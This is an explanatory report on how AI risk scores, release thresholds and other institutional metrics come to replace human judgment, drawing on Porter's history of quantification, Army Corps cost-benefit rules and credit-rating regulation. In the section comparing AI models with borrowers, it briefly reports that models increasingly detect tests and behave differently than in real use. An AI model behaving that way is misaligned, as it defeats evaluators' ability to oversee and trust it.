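# How numerical AI risk scores and safety metrics displace human judgment in institutions

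## What does it mean for a score to replace judgment?

Companies, regulators and courts increasingly act on numbers that describe or come from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. An AI company compares a new model's test results with a limit before releasing the model. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose models took more than a certain amount of computation to train. A bank checks an applicant's credit score before lending, and some American judges read a computed estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend. A person or committee usually keeps the formal power to decide, but how much of the decision they still make varies a good deal.

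Quantification means producing and using numbers to describe something that words could also describe. Historians and sociologists had studied it for decades before AI companies wrote their first safety policies, and much of what they learned applies to AI. Theodore Porter's history of why officials turn to numbers is a standard work. The question for AI is when a number stops informing a decision and starts determining it. This report uses "displacement" to mean that a score determines a decision that people are nominally still making.

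### The vocabulary

An *evaluation* is any structured test of an AI system, whether or not it yields a number. For example, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asks outside specialists to try its models on real tasks from their own fields and give structured feedback, which need not be numerical, on what the models can do.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, such as five hundred virology questions and an answer key. It lets people compare one system with another. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to land surveying, where surveyors cut a groove in a surface to support a levelling rod and measured heights from it. AI companies now care a great deal about their benchmark results. The paper cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high result on a single benchmark.

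A *score*, or metric, is a number that stands for a quality of interest. For example, the share of virology questions that a model answers correctly might stand for how much it could help someone with bad intentions. Anyone can check the share, but how much the model could help has to be inferred from it, and that inference is shaky if the questions come from a textbook and the danger lies in laboratory work.

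A *threshold* is a value at which a rule requires something different to happen. The AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, presumes that a general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which draws on older industries, distinguishes thresholds for computation, capability (what a model can do) and risk (how likely and how severe a harm is). American aviation has a risk threshold, under which the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Computation is the easiest of the three to measure but the least directly related to the harms people fear. Risk is the hardest to measure for AI, and companies have mostly settled on capability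 thresholds.

A *risk tier* is one of a few ordered categories of risk, each with its own obligations. The chip maker NVIDIA sorts its models into five tiers, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts. The leader of the business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment for models in the fourth tier, and an independent committee must approve it for models in the fifth.

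A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published policy linking dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards ("frontier" models are the most capable of the day). It usually consists of conditional promises. For example, a company may promise to tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological weapon. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power, they typically contain no explicit numerical limit on risk. Some do use numbers to measure capability, though. xAI, for example, sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks.

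*Discretion* is an official's authority to decide a case when no rule fixes the answer. *Deliberation* is weighing reasons for and against a decision, with the power to decide either way. An official can have discretion without ever deliberating, by signing whatever they are given. A panel that spends three hours discussing a release that company policy already forbids is not deliberating either, however good the discussion, because it cannot approve the release.

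### One model, four uses of the same number

Suppose a company wants to sell access to its new model. One of its tests scores how much the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, from 0 to 100, where higher is worse. The cut-off is 60, and the model scores 62. A five-person release committee must decide what to do. The committee also has a report from biologists who spent two weeks with the model and found its written advice good but its troubleshooting poor. A third document shows that the company's filters stop most dangerous requests but miss some.

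In this meeting, the committee can use the score of 62 as evidence, a starting point, a default or a trigger. These categories are this report's own working scheme, and real committees shift between them, sometimes in one afternoon.

When a score is used as evidence, the 62 is one item in the file, alongside the biologists' report and the filter results, and the cut-off does little more than mark where the test's designers began to worry. The chair has to ask what an amateur could do with this model that he could not do last month, and the members answer from the whole file. They might release the model because it is bad at the troubleshooting where amateurs tend to fail, or hold it because the filters leak. Either way, the reasons recorded in the minutes would be much the same if the model had scored 58. Bengio and colleagues describe present practice in roughly this way, writing that consequential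 release decisions "partially rely" on evaluations.

A score can replace judgment by setting the starting point for a discussion. Suppose a committee opens its meeting with the fact that a model scored 62 on a risk test, two points over the limit for release. One member points out that repeated runs of the test differ by about three points. The committee takes off five points for the biologists' report and adds two back because the model's filters are leaky. It concludes that the model is "really a 59" and releases it, with closer monitoring of users. The members have to give a reason for each adjustment, but not for starting at 62. If the score had been 85, the same report and filters would have left the model far over the limit. Considerations that nobody can express in points, such as whether the company should be selling this product at all, are also harder to raise.

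**Default.** Now suppose the company's policy keeps any model that scores 60 or above off the market unless the committee records its reasons for releasing it. The committee can hold the model with one line in the minutes. Releasing it requires an *override*, a decision that departs from what the score or its threshold recommends, and the members have to write down why the biologists' findings outweigh the 62 and sign it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests other ways to let a threshold inform a decision without determining it, such as running further in-depth tests or notifying the board or the regulator, either of which might hold a veto. The AI Act's figure of 10²⁵ is also a default, since it creates a presumption that stands until someone rebuts it. The company's policy also contains a less visible default towards release, because nobody has to write anything when a model scores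 59.

Under the strictest policy, the score is a trigger, and the company never releases a model that scores 60 or above. The committee can check that staff ran the right test on the right model and added up the score correctly, but if the model scored 62, it can't approve the release. The biologists' report can't change that decision. People exercised judgment earlier, when they chose the test and set the threshold at 60.

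In actual AI frameworks, crossing a threshold often doesn't determine whether a model is released. Instead, the company must add safeguards or, at NVIDIA's upper tiers, approval moves to a more senior body. A score can therefore determine who makes the decision without determining the outcome. Meta's framework is closer to the invented policy because the company does not release models in its "high" tier, but people judge which tier a model belongs in.

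### The test for displacement

A score has displaced the judgment of a decision-making body if the body could not have decided otherwise, or if it cannot give its reasons without citing the score.

The first question is whether the committee could have decided differently, and formal authority to do so is not enough. Members who receive the file an hour before launch, or who remember that the last person to override the score lost her position, have no real chance to decide differently. The second question is whether members can give reasons based on facts about the world, such as what the model would enable an amateur to do and what the filters catch. "It scored 62 and the limit is 60" is a reason only for someone who has already accepted the limit.

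The committee that used the 62 as evidence passes on both questions. The committee under a trigger fails the first, even if its members can explain the danger very well, because the model would have been withheld whatever they thought. For starting points and defaults, the answer depends on how the committee behaves, and the questions are most useful here. Two companies can have the same policy and reach the same outcome, yet one committee withholds the model for reasons it could have given without the hazard test, while the other withholds it because nobody wanted to write the memo.

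Agreement with the score proves little, because a committee that follows it forty times in a row may have thought hard each time and found it right. People are also good at finding reasons for what they have already done, so an answer to the second question can easily be a rationalization. A single decision is therefore weak evidence. It is better to look at a series of decisions, especially those where the score conflicted with the rest of the file. If the company abolishes the committee and applies the rule automatically, the test should not count this as displacement, because no one claims to be making the decision that the score now determines.

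A legal dispute in Germany raised nearly the same issue. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96 per cent and outlined its method, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that lenders made the actual decisions. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, so the case depended on whether calculating the score counted as a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) ruled that it does when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had reported that lenders almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low.

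In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomed the ruling but pointed to an awkward legal consequence. Some lenders treat the score as one factor among many, while others automatically refuse everyone below a cut-off, so the same number may be a decision at one bank and a piece of information at another. SCHUFA has to tell people in advance whether they face an automated decision, but it cannot know how each lender will use the score. The invented committee's score likewise stayed at 62 throughout. Displacement comes from how people use a score, so inspecting the score alone will not reveal it.

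Displacing judgment may be good or bad. A tired or self-interested committee can make worse decisions than it would by following a numerical rule. One reason to bind a company in advance, given in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, is that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that whatever risk they face is acceptable. There is a serious argument that following numbers sometimes leads to better decisions than human judgment does, and the two questions do not settle it.

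### Scores about AI and scores about people

Benchmark results and risk tiers rate AI systems, while bail and credit scores are numbers that algorithms, often fairly simple ones, assign to people. Researchers have studied the effects of bail and credit scores for much longer, and most of the field evidence on the displacement of judgment comes from that research.

The evidence from courts and banks bears on AI releases because the people deciding are in a similar position. In both settings, officials have discretion but are given a score and a cut-off, and they know that someone may later ask why they departed from it. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a habit of the person reading the score, so there is no obvious reason for it to disappear when the score describes an AI model. Courts and banks also make thousands of similar decisions,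 so researchers can compare what people decided with what the score recommended and, with some difficulty, find out what happened afterward.

AI release decisions come with far less outcome data than lending decisions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a small number of high-stakes choices, such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model, with so little data from past incidents that risk estimates have to rely mostly on modelling and expert judgment. SCHUFA predicts whether someone will repay by placing her in a group of comparable people whose behaviour it knows. No one has a comparable group of released models, some followed by disaster and some not, so the 62 is not the probability of any outcome. A release committee probably has better grounds than a lender for departing from its number, but it will get less feedback on whether it was right to do so.

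AI models also differ from borrowers in how they respond to being scored. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators trying to work out how a model that can detect that it is being tested would behave in real use. A borrower who pays her bills on time to raise her score has still paid them on time, but a model's good behaviour in a test it has recognised doesn't show that it will behave well in real use.

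A defendant does not run his own risk assessment, but an AI company may build the model, choose the tests, set the cut-off and make the decision. Outside testing is growing. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators, amid doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. This testing still depends on the companies' voluntary cooperation, according to Axios. Judges can be tempted to defer to a score that someone else produced. A company can also be tempted to produce the score it wants, and studies of judges and loan officers can tell us little about that temptation.

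## Why do institutions come to rely on numbers?

Organisations often adopt numerical cut-offs even though these limit their options, sometimes over the protests of their own experts. The best-known explanation comes from Theodore Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter thinks officials took up strict numerical rules mostly because outsiders suspected them of bias and they lacked the standing to ignore the suspicion. He disputes the usual view that administrators were mainly copying a method that had succeeded in physics and engineering.

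### Porter's argument

When nobody is challenging them, experts in a small group who know each other can usually rely on a colleague's judgment. Porter's (1996) *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, a short restatement of his book *Trust in Numbers*, argues that skill, negotiation and trust matter in every science, including the hard ones. Jerome Ravetz's review of the book, *In Numbers We Trust*, in Issues in Science and Technology, highlights its example of high-energy physicists, who rely mainly on a finely graded sense of one another's reliability.

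Outsiders can't tell whether an expert judged well. A farmer whose valley the government declines to protect from floods, for example, doesn't know whether the engineer made a sound decision or did a senator a favour. If the engineer belongs to a body that everyone defers to, the farmer's suspicion has little effect. Otherwise the engineer needs a defence, and a good one is that he followed a published rule that would have given anyone else the same result. Porter uses the term *mechanical objectivity* for objectivity sought by following explicit rules instead of trusting experts. A rule can be objective in this sense and still give wrong answers.

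Experts who use numbers to defend themselves give up discretion. Critics can do real damage to a cost-benefit analyst by showing that the analyst was creative, and Porter describes the analysts' position as "a kind of power grounded in a presumption of impotence". He therefore sees a profession's complete devotion to calculation as a sign of weakness, because a strong profession has the authority to interpret its own numbers.

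Citizens and tax authorities, for example, put up with thousands of pages of income tax rules because they don't trust each other. Nobody has found a formula for what each citizen fairly owes, and an expert who examined every household might set fairer taxes than the tax code does. But citizens would suspect the expert of favouritism, and the authorities would suspect citizens of exaggerating their hardship.

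Porter also notes that formal tests of statistical significance, which estimate how easily chance could produce a result, took hold first in applied and contested fields. In psychology they entered through parapsychology, where every claim was suspect, and through educational testing, where scores strengthened principals' position against teachers. In medicine they entered largely through drug testing, where regulators wanted a check on companies and doctors. This order is decent evidence that administrators and social scientists were not simply imitating physics, since physics should then have had the strict rules first. It is weaker evidence about motive because, as Porter accepts, messy data on people are also a good technical reason to use statistics.

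### Dams, rivals and the ratio of benefits to costs

Porter's most detailed case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and navigation channels. According to his chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people early in the twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, so it had little need to standardise them. The National Research Council's *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004) dates the Corps's first standard procedures to the 1920s, when growing budgets brought demands for accountability. But the congressmen who oversaw the Corps were eager to win projects for their own districts and did not examine its calculations closely.

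The *Flood Control Act, 1936* provided that the federal government should take part in flood control where the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs, and where the lives and social security of people would otherwise suffer. The first condition became the working rule. From then on, the Army Corps of Engineers had to find a ratio of benefits to costs above one before Congress could authorise a flood-control project. The Act gave responsibility for rivers to the War Department, which ran the Corps, and for controlling run-off and soil erosion to the Department of Agriculture.

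The Act changed little at first. Porter gives as much weight to the sudden growth in spending, which brought stronger opponents. Electricity companies regarded power from public dams as creeping socialism, and they argued that the Corps had overstated its benefits by ignoring how demand for power varies over the day. Railroads said the same about canals. Both sent people to the previously cosy congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it had sampled traffic, forecast freight, compared a waterway with the alternatives and chosen an interest rate. They won few of these fights, but engineers who have to defend such choices to hostile lawyers soon want written rules for making them.

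Other agencies did more damage because they had their own numbers. The Bureau of Reclamation, the Interior Department agency that built irrigation dams in the arid West, competed with the Army Corps of Engineers to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between irrigation and flood-control benefits was to decide which agency got the job. Each agency used its own method to calculate the benefits, and each method favoured the agency that used it. Congress backed the Corps, and President Roosevelt backed the Bureau.

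The dispute over how to measure irrigation was also about whether large landowners would get cheap water. An interviewee in an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers recalled that local water users wanted the Corps because then they would not have to pay for the water, while the Bureau wanted to uphold the reclamation laws. According to a later court opinion published by Justia, those laws aimed to spread the benefits of federal water among farmers of modest means, and owners of more than 160 acres fought to escape them. Congress authorised the dam in 1944 as a flood-control project, and it was substantially complete ten years later.

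After such a fight, the agencies wanted common rules, but they struggled to agree on them. Another interviewee in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers histories described the dispute over the first draft. The Bureau wanted to count a farm's gross crop income as the benefit of irrigation, while the Corps wanted to subtract the farmer's costs, which would have left very few irrigation projects worth building. Yet the Corps itself counted the gross value of crops that floods destroyed, and its categories of benefit were so loose that "you could do almost anything you want". A joint committee issued a guide, known as the Green Book, in 1950. Resources for the Future's *New Guidelines for Water* points out that the agencies did not have to follow it, but the Bureau of the Budget issued its own circular in 1952. Politics had created a demand for economics, and the agencies increasingly recruited academic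 economists to ground the methods in theory.

The ratio stayed in use after the quarrels ended. By the 1960s, according to Resources for the Future's *Waterway Criteria*, the ratio of one to one had "attained the authority of dogma", although the Corps knew of biases in its own estimates. Many economists disliked this use of their method. Eleven prominent ones, led by Kenneth Arrow, advised in 1996 that agency heads should consider cost-benefit results and explain large departures from them, but should not be bound by a strict test. The National Research Council found in 2004 that the Corps still had to apply the ratio as a strict decision rule. The Corps could not recommend a project below one, whatever else its engineers knew, while Congress still had a choice about projects above one. Much of the judgment had moved into the benefit estimates, where fewer people could see it.

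### Experts who kept their discretion

French state engineers had the method long before the Americans. In 1844 Jules Dupuit, an engineer in the corps of bridges and roads, published a way to measure the value of a bridge or canal to its users. The engineers went on calculating such benefits through the century and also came under pressure to turn their judgments into rules, but they still made the final decisions. Rob Hagendijk, who reviewed *Trust in Numbers* and its reception, summarises Porter's explanation that the engineers formed a professional elite firmly built into a centralised state.

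The École Polytechnique, founded in 1794, gave French state engineers a collective identity they had previously lacked, according to *From Technical Corps to Technocratic Power*. Picon, a historian of engineering, finds that British and French engineers of the early nineteenth century differed less in training or skill than in ambition. The British wanted the standing of physicians and lawyers, while the French saw themselves as almost political figures. A railway company could embarrass an American colonel at a hearing, but it was much harder to embarrass a French engineer, who belonged to the body that would judge the complaint.

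British actuaries, who calculate premiums and reserves for insurers, had less power than this but also held out, even though life insurers had a poor record. Promoters provisionally registered 47 life insurance companies in 1845, and none survived to 1887, according to the Encyclopedia of Actuarial Science's *History of Actuarial Profession* (2004). Charles Dickens put a fraudulent insurer into *Martin Chuzzlewit*. In 1853 a House of Commons committee asked how the public could know that an insurer's accounts were accurate. The actuary Samuel Ingall replied, "I think the best security is the character of the parties giving them," and William Farr told the committee that "actuaries are gentlemen".

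The actuaries also argued, more substantially, that a sound company depended on judgment about its particular business, and that a formula imposed by the state might produce "uniform errors" (a phrase from Porter's account, quoted by the blog Surfing Complexity). One witness to an earlier committee feared that the government actuary would be a brilliant young mathematician with no experience of insurance. The committee of 1853 largely agreed with the profession. When the actuaries' own journal introduced *The report from the Select Committee on Assurance Associations*, it noted with pleasure how closely the recommendations matched resolutions that the Institute of Actuaries had passed that April.

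American accountants made nearly the same argument as the London actuaries in the 1920s and 1930s, and lost. Their leaders said that published figures were often misleading without an expert's interpretation. Regulators worried that investors would lose confidence in accounts that depended on interpretation, and the accountants had to write uniform standards themselves to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating every rule. Their technical case for judgment was about as good as the actuaries' had been, but they were answering to a suspicious regulator on behalf of shareholders they didn't know, while the actuaries were dealing with fellow gentlemen.

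Rawlings (2018), in *A Sacred Trust for the Future*, traces British insurance law to fierce divisions within the industry, so character does not fully explain the London case either. In 1870, after a large insurer collapsed, Parliament closed the life insurance market to casual entrants and imposed new duties on existing companies. Even then, it relied mostly on deposits and published accounts, and let actuaries decide how to value liabilities.

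### What Porter leaves out

Porter explains who wants numbers and when, but says less about what happens to the things being counted. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) analyses commensuration, the turning of different qualities into amounts on one common scale, as a form of power. The Corps' guidance for 2002, for example, valued a day of general recreation at between $2.90 and $8.69, and analysts used a points system to choose a figure within the range. They could then add the value of a day on a lake to the value of electricity and saved crops. They had good reason to invent a figure, because without one the day on the lake would count for nothing in the ratio.

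Some people refuse to have their losses priced. Wendy Espeland's book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) follows a Bureau of Reclamation plan for the Orme Dam in Arizona, which would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. The Yavapai would not sell. Analysts could enter the land as a cost, but that treated it as something enough water could outweigh, which the Yavapai denied. The government dropped the dam in 1981. Commensuration, the measurement of different things on a single scale, helps explain why a committee that starts from a score has trouble raising an objection that nobody can express in points, even if every member is sincere and under no outside pressure.

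Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) is about checks that continue even though nobody can say whether they work. Power, a British accounting scholar, described how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities from the 1980s onward. Since an auditor cannot directly inspect the quality of teaching or care, the organisation builds records and internal controls for the auditor to check instead. Power called the result a ritual of verification. It reassures outsiders, who usually respond to a scandal by asking for better audits and seldom ask whether auditing is the right tool. Porter's engineers had a real decision to make, whether to build a dam, but Power explains why an institution may produce scores that nobody uses to decide anything. He infers that many audits are empty from how hard it is to show their benefits, but benefits that are hard to show may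 still exist.

Research on blame avoidance explains why officials with secure authority might want a rule. Kent Weaver's *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) starts from the observation that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. One way to escape blame is to let a rule make the decision. A legislature that ties pensions to a price index, for example, no longer has to vote on each increase or cut. Weaver's officials welcome such rules, whereas the experts Porter describes accept them reluctantly under pressure from hostile outsiders.

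*A Theory of Risk Colonization* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) separates the risks that a regulator exists to manage, such as floods or poisonings, from the risks to the regulator itself, such as lawsuits and lost legitimacy. Demands for openness expose the limits of what any regulator can prevent. Describing its work in terms of risk makes those limits easier to defend, because a failure can then count as one that the agency had knowingly tolerated. Over time, the way the regulator manages risks to itself shapes how it manages risks to the public. The release committee with its score of 62 faces both kinds of risk, since an amateur might make a pathogen and a journalist might find out that the company sold a model two points over its own limit. Holding the model reduces both risks. A model that scores 58 but worries the biologists is a harder case, because the cut-off protects the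 company's reputation without reducing the risk of a pathogen.

### Numbers that spread because they work

A sceptic can reply that many numbers spread simply because they are useful. The political origin of a measure tells us little about whether it is good. Christianity Today's *Why We Trust Numbers More Than People* (1997), a review of Porter's book, recalls that eighteenth-century regions of Europe each had their own bushel and regarded it as a symbol of liberty. It took state power to replace these local measures, but people today are happy with standard ones, which make trade between strangers much easier.

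Much of this objection dissolves once using numbers is separated from having to obey them. British actuaries worked with mortality tables every day because the tables helped them set premiums, but they still refused to let a formula judge their companies. Usefulness explains why they calculated, while Porter's account is about why some experts must obey the calculation and others need not. But binding rules can be useful too. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin that began in 2017, Porter said that officials who hand out welfare according to their own sense of need may favour people close to them, and that this is especially bad for anyone whom others see as different. Outsiders' distrust is sometimes justified, and a binding rule is then a reasonable remedy.

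The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Professions that fight publicly for their autonomy leave transcripts for historians to study, while an office that adopted a scoring rule to save time left no such record. Porter does include experts who successfully resisted, so he didn't only pick cases where numbers won. But his cases contain few institutions that faced deep suspicion and answered it some other way, as courts have long done, mainly through open hearings, written reasons and appeals. The Corps comparison is probably his best evidence, because the same agency changed its behaviour when its opponents changed. However, spending rose enormously in the same years, and larger budgets might have brought standard procedures without any railroads or rivals.

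### When to expect it, and whether AI fits

With those reservations, the cases suggest that different pressures shape an institution's reliance on numbers in different ways. Outside distrust makes a body show its working, as the utilities and railroads made the Corps do. The result becomes binding only if the body also lacks the authority to say that its judgment is final. The French engineers faced distrust too, but they had that authority. Rivals with their own calculations create pressure for uniform methods, because agencies cannot settle a dispute when their calculations give different ratios. Distance favours simple measures that are understood everywhere, like the standard bushel, because the people relying on the number cannot inspect the case themselves. Fear of blame can produce a rule even where the other pressures are weak.

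AI companies only partly fit this list. Many outsiders distrust them, and their customers and critics are far from the laboratory. But in most countries an AI company can sell a model without anyone's permission, so it has strong authority over the release. On Porter's account, such a company should calculate a lot but bind itself little, as the French engineers did. The frontier safety frameworks roughly fit this pattern, with many tests and few numerical limits on risk. xAI's benchmark cut-offs are closer to mechanical objectivity, although the company chose them itself. Rivalry among AI companies also differs from rivalry among dam-builders. Competitors publish better scores on the same benchmarks, but they have no hearing at which to cross-examine each other's safety estimates.

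Regulators fit Porter's account better. The European Commission's AI Office is new, it oversees companies that know far more about their models than it does, and it has to treat firms alike across 27 countries while expecting lawsuits. Porter would predict a simple public number, and the AI Act's computation threshold is one. But computation is also easy to measure and known early, so a fully trusted regulator might have chosen the same threshold. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold on other grounds, so it has kept some discretion. Legal challenges would be a better test. If companies contest those designations in court, Porter's account predicts that the Commission will write longer rules for counting operations and designate fewer models on judgment alone.

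## How does a score go from advice to decision?

A score usually enters an institution as advice and comes to replace staff judgment through a series of later changes, rather than through one outright decision. Different people make these changes over several years, and each looks sensible, but together they leave little room to depart from the score. Regulators write it into rules, and private parties write it into contracts. Someone cuts the scale into categories, so that a small difference in the number leads to a large difference in treatment. Managers demand reasons only from people who depart from the score. The organisation may also spend less staff time looking at cases independently. People pass the number on to others who never saw the case and have no other information about it.

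These changes can come in any order. Most of them happened with credit ratings in American finance and with a risk score for Dutch families claiming childcare benefit. In both cases, insiders doubted the number at the time, but its influence still grew. The incentives of individual officials explain much of this.

### Blame and the doubtful official

Suppose an official suspects that a score is wrong about a case, and let *p* be her confidence that it is wrong. Say, for illustration, that she gets 1 unit of blame if she follows a wrong score, because anyone might have done the same, and 10 units if she departs from a correct one. She gets no blame when her choice turns out to be correct.

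Her expected blame is *p* × 1 if she follows the score and (1 − *p*) × 10 if she departs from it. Departing is the safer choice for her only when

10(1 − *p*) < *p*

10 < 11*p*

*p* > 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

An official who is 80 per cent sure the score is wrong can expect 0.8 units of blame for following it and 2 units for departing from it. If she wants to protect herself, she will follow a score she thinks is probably wrong.

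If the two mistakes carry the same penalty, the condition becomes 1 − *p* < *p*, so she departs when *p* exceeds one half and does whatever she thinks is more likely to be right. In general, if the penalty is D for wrongly departing and F for wrongly following, she should depart when *p* exceeds D/(D + F). This threshold depends only on the ratio of the penalties, so an institution that doubles both to make its staff more careful does not change when they should depart.

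Paperwork also raises the break-even point. If departing requires a memo that takes her *c* units of effort, whether or not she is right, the break-even point becomes (D + *c*)/(D + F). With both penalties at 1 and a memo that takes half a unit, she has to be 75 per cent sure. If the memo takes a full unit, she gains nothing by departing even when she is certain.

Real officials also care about getting the case right. If either mistake adds 10 units of regret to the blame, the break-even point in the first example falls from 91 per cent to about 65 per cent (20/31). The model also assumes that both kinds of mistake come to light, but mistakes made by following a score often go unnoticed. A lender rarely learns that an applicant it refused would have repaid. The model shows only the direction of the incentive, and experiments on officials using risk scores test how strongly people respond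 to it.

### Credit ratings, from opinion to requirement

American courts gave investors an incentive to rely on bond ratings before any regulator did. Flandreau and Sławatyniec (2013) found in *Understanding rating addiction* that courts were treating ratings as a standard of prudence well before the 1930s. A trustee who had bought a highly rated bond then had a ready defence if it failed, while one who had relied on his own analysis had to persuade a judge that the analysis was sound.

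Credit ratings began as private opinions. John Moody started publishing them in 1909, using letter codes such as AAA to indicate how likely a borrower was to default. Investors bought his manuals because they could not study every distant company that issued bonds. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (2021), a history based on the archives of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), cites an estimate that Moody's had at most four staff between 1920 and 1935. By 1936 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, was limiting banks to securities that "recognized rating manuals" listed as investment grade. The New York Stock Exchange later required its members to use ratings when working out how much capital they needed.

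The SEC had its own capital rule for brokers. A broker had to count some of its securities at less than face value, a reduction known as a haircut, and from 1942 the SEC set the haircuts itself. After at least fifty brokers failed between 1968 and 1970, endangering their customers' savings, the SEC decided to write one rule for the whole industry. Its draft of December 1972 did not mention ratings. The idea of using them came during the public consultation, mostly from firms close to the Stock Exchange. Of the 151 letters the SEC received, thirteen mentioned the rating agencies and nine included a request to make ratings mandatory.

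Some SEC staff disliked the idea of using credit ratings. One official in the division writing the rule preferred to rely on market prices. The SEC had just investigated the collapse of the railroad Penn Central and found that a Moody's division had rated its debt "prime" until three weeks before the bankruptcy, although people there knew the railroad was in trouble. In September 1973 Lee Pickard, the official most involved in the rule, said that staff were "still not certain" about using ratings. Less than two months later, the SEC published a proposal that included them. The final rule of June 1975 tied some haircuts to the ratings of at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", without naming any. A letter to Lehman Brothers the following March named Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch. No member of Congress or editorial writer at a major newspaper seems to have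 taken notice.

In 1975 the SEC used the term "nationally recognized statistical rating organization" in a rule about haircuts, the deductions brokers take from the value of their securities when calculating their capital. The SEC later described this purpose as narrow, but other rule-makers borrowed the term. Congress used it in a 1984 mortgage law, the Labor Department used it in pension rules in 1988, and an internal SEC report in 2003 found it in a wide range of federal, state and foreign regulations, including rules for insurers and universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* notes that the SEC never defined the term or said how an agency could qualify. Officials who put it into a pension rule were relying on the SEC's recognition of agencies whose work they had probably never examined.

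Historians disagree about how much the 1975 rule mattered. The economic historian Richard Sylla treats it as a detail in the history of an industry that investors valued anyway, while the law professor Frank Partnoy thinks it gave a few agencies a regulatory licence that let them prosper even when their ratings told investors little. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* cites research that supports Partnoy on one point. When the SEC recognises a new agency, that agency's ratings quickly start to affect what the companies it rates pay to borrow. Recognition doesn't change what the agency's analysts know, so the legal status itself gives its ratings some of their influence. This is probably the best evidence for any of the changes that make a score binding, although the court cases show that regulators strengthened an existing habit of relying on ratings.

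International capital rules show the effect of cutting a scale into categories. Under the standard method in Basel II, published by an international committee of bank supervisors in 2004, a bank had to hold capital equal to 8 per cent of its loans, with each loan weighted by the borrower's rating. For companies the weight was 20 per cent for ratings from AAA to AA−, 50 per cent for the A range, 100 per cent from BBB+ to BB−, and 150 per cent below that. A $100 million loan needed $1.6 million of capital if the borrower was rated AA− and $4 million if it was rated A+, one notch lower. A three-notch fall from AAA to AA− did not change the requirement. Unrated borrowers had a weight of 100 per cent, so a weak company could get a lower weight by having no rating. Compute cut-offs in AI law create the same kind of jump in requirements between two nearly identical models.

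In the 2000s, banks pooled thousands of home loans, sold securities backed by them, and paid an agency to rate those securities. The agencies had started charging issuers instead of readers around 1970, and critics blame this arrangement for overly favourable ratings. Hardly any buyers could inspect the loans, and the rating determined whether many pension funds and banks could hold a security and how much capital they needed. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. The rules then made things worse, because the downgrades raised many banks' capital requirements and could force many funds to sell at the same time.

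### Taking the ratings out again

Congress responded with section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a rare attempt to turn a binding score back into advice by law. According to the legal scholar Mollengarden, the section required every federal agency to identify references to ratings in its regulations, remove them, and replace them with its own standard of creditworthiness.

Regulators struggled to replace credit ratings in their rules. *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance* (De Pascalis, 2016) attributes the form of the new rules partly to the lack of a universally accepted alternative. The 2012 rule *Alternatives to the Use of External Credit Ratings*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, required banks to judge for themselves whether an issuer could meet its commitments. According to CU Times (2014), credit unions had to check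 creditworthiness before buying a security and keep checking afterwards. They could still consult ratings but no longer rely on them alone.

Commissioner Peirce (2023) pointed out in *Statement on Final Rule to Implement Section 939A(b) of the Dodd-Frank Act* that the SEC took until June 2023, almost thirteen years after the Act, to replace the credit ratings in one of its trading rules. Her colleague Lizarraga (2023) explained that the new standard relies on credit risk models, so the SEC replaced one calculated number with another. Outside the United States, the Basel standards still use ratings to set risk weights, and the law firm Chapman and Cutler notes that this conflicts with section 939A.

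Reliance on credit ratings fell in American regulations but rose in private contracts. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income* used text analysis of bond funds' investment mandates to find which ones restrict managers by rating. Between 2010 and 2020, the share of funds whose mandates ignored ratings fell by nearly half in both America and Europe. By the end of that period, 94 per cent of American funds and 65 per cent of European ones used ratings in their mandates. The study's explanation is that investors need a simple way to limit what a fund manager does with their money and have no better one. The figures don't measure how much attention managers pay to ratings within those limits, but they are evidence that regulation was not the only thing keeping ratings in use.

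### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

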